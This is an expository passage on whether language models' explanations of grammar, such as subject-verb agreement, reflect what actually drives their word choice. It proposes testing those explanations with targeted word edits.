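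*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) cautions that failing to find introspection in language models does not prove that they lack it. It suggests that, if they do lack it, a model's replies about grammar may draw on something like factual knowledge, like knowing a recipe for bread, while its choice of words draws on a separate, implicit knowledge of the language.

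A model that correctly explains subject-verb agreement has therefore shown that it knows the rule, but not that it used it. Such an explanation would also be of little help to a predictor in an experiment like Mayne and colleagues'. Most observers would already expect the model to follow the rule, so the explanation would add nothing when the model follows it and would reinforce a wrong prediction when it does not.

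An explanation that departs from the rule is more useful, such as Gemini-Pro's false claim that two sentences were "syntactically identical". But the model may have produced its answer for another reason and generated the claim afterwards, so a developer should test it. If an explanation attributes "are" to "surgeons", changing that word to "surgeon" should change the verb, and changing "chef" to "chefs" should not.

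Those two edits would be worth trying whatever the model had written. A self-explanation is most useful when it mentions something the developer had not thought to test, such as the punctuation or a word in another clause. If it mentions nothing unusual, the developer learns very little about whether the model has a fault.
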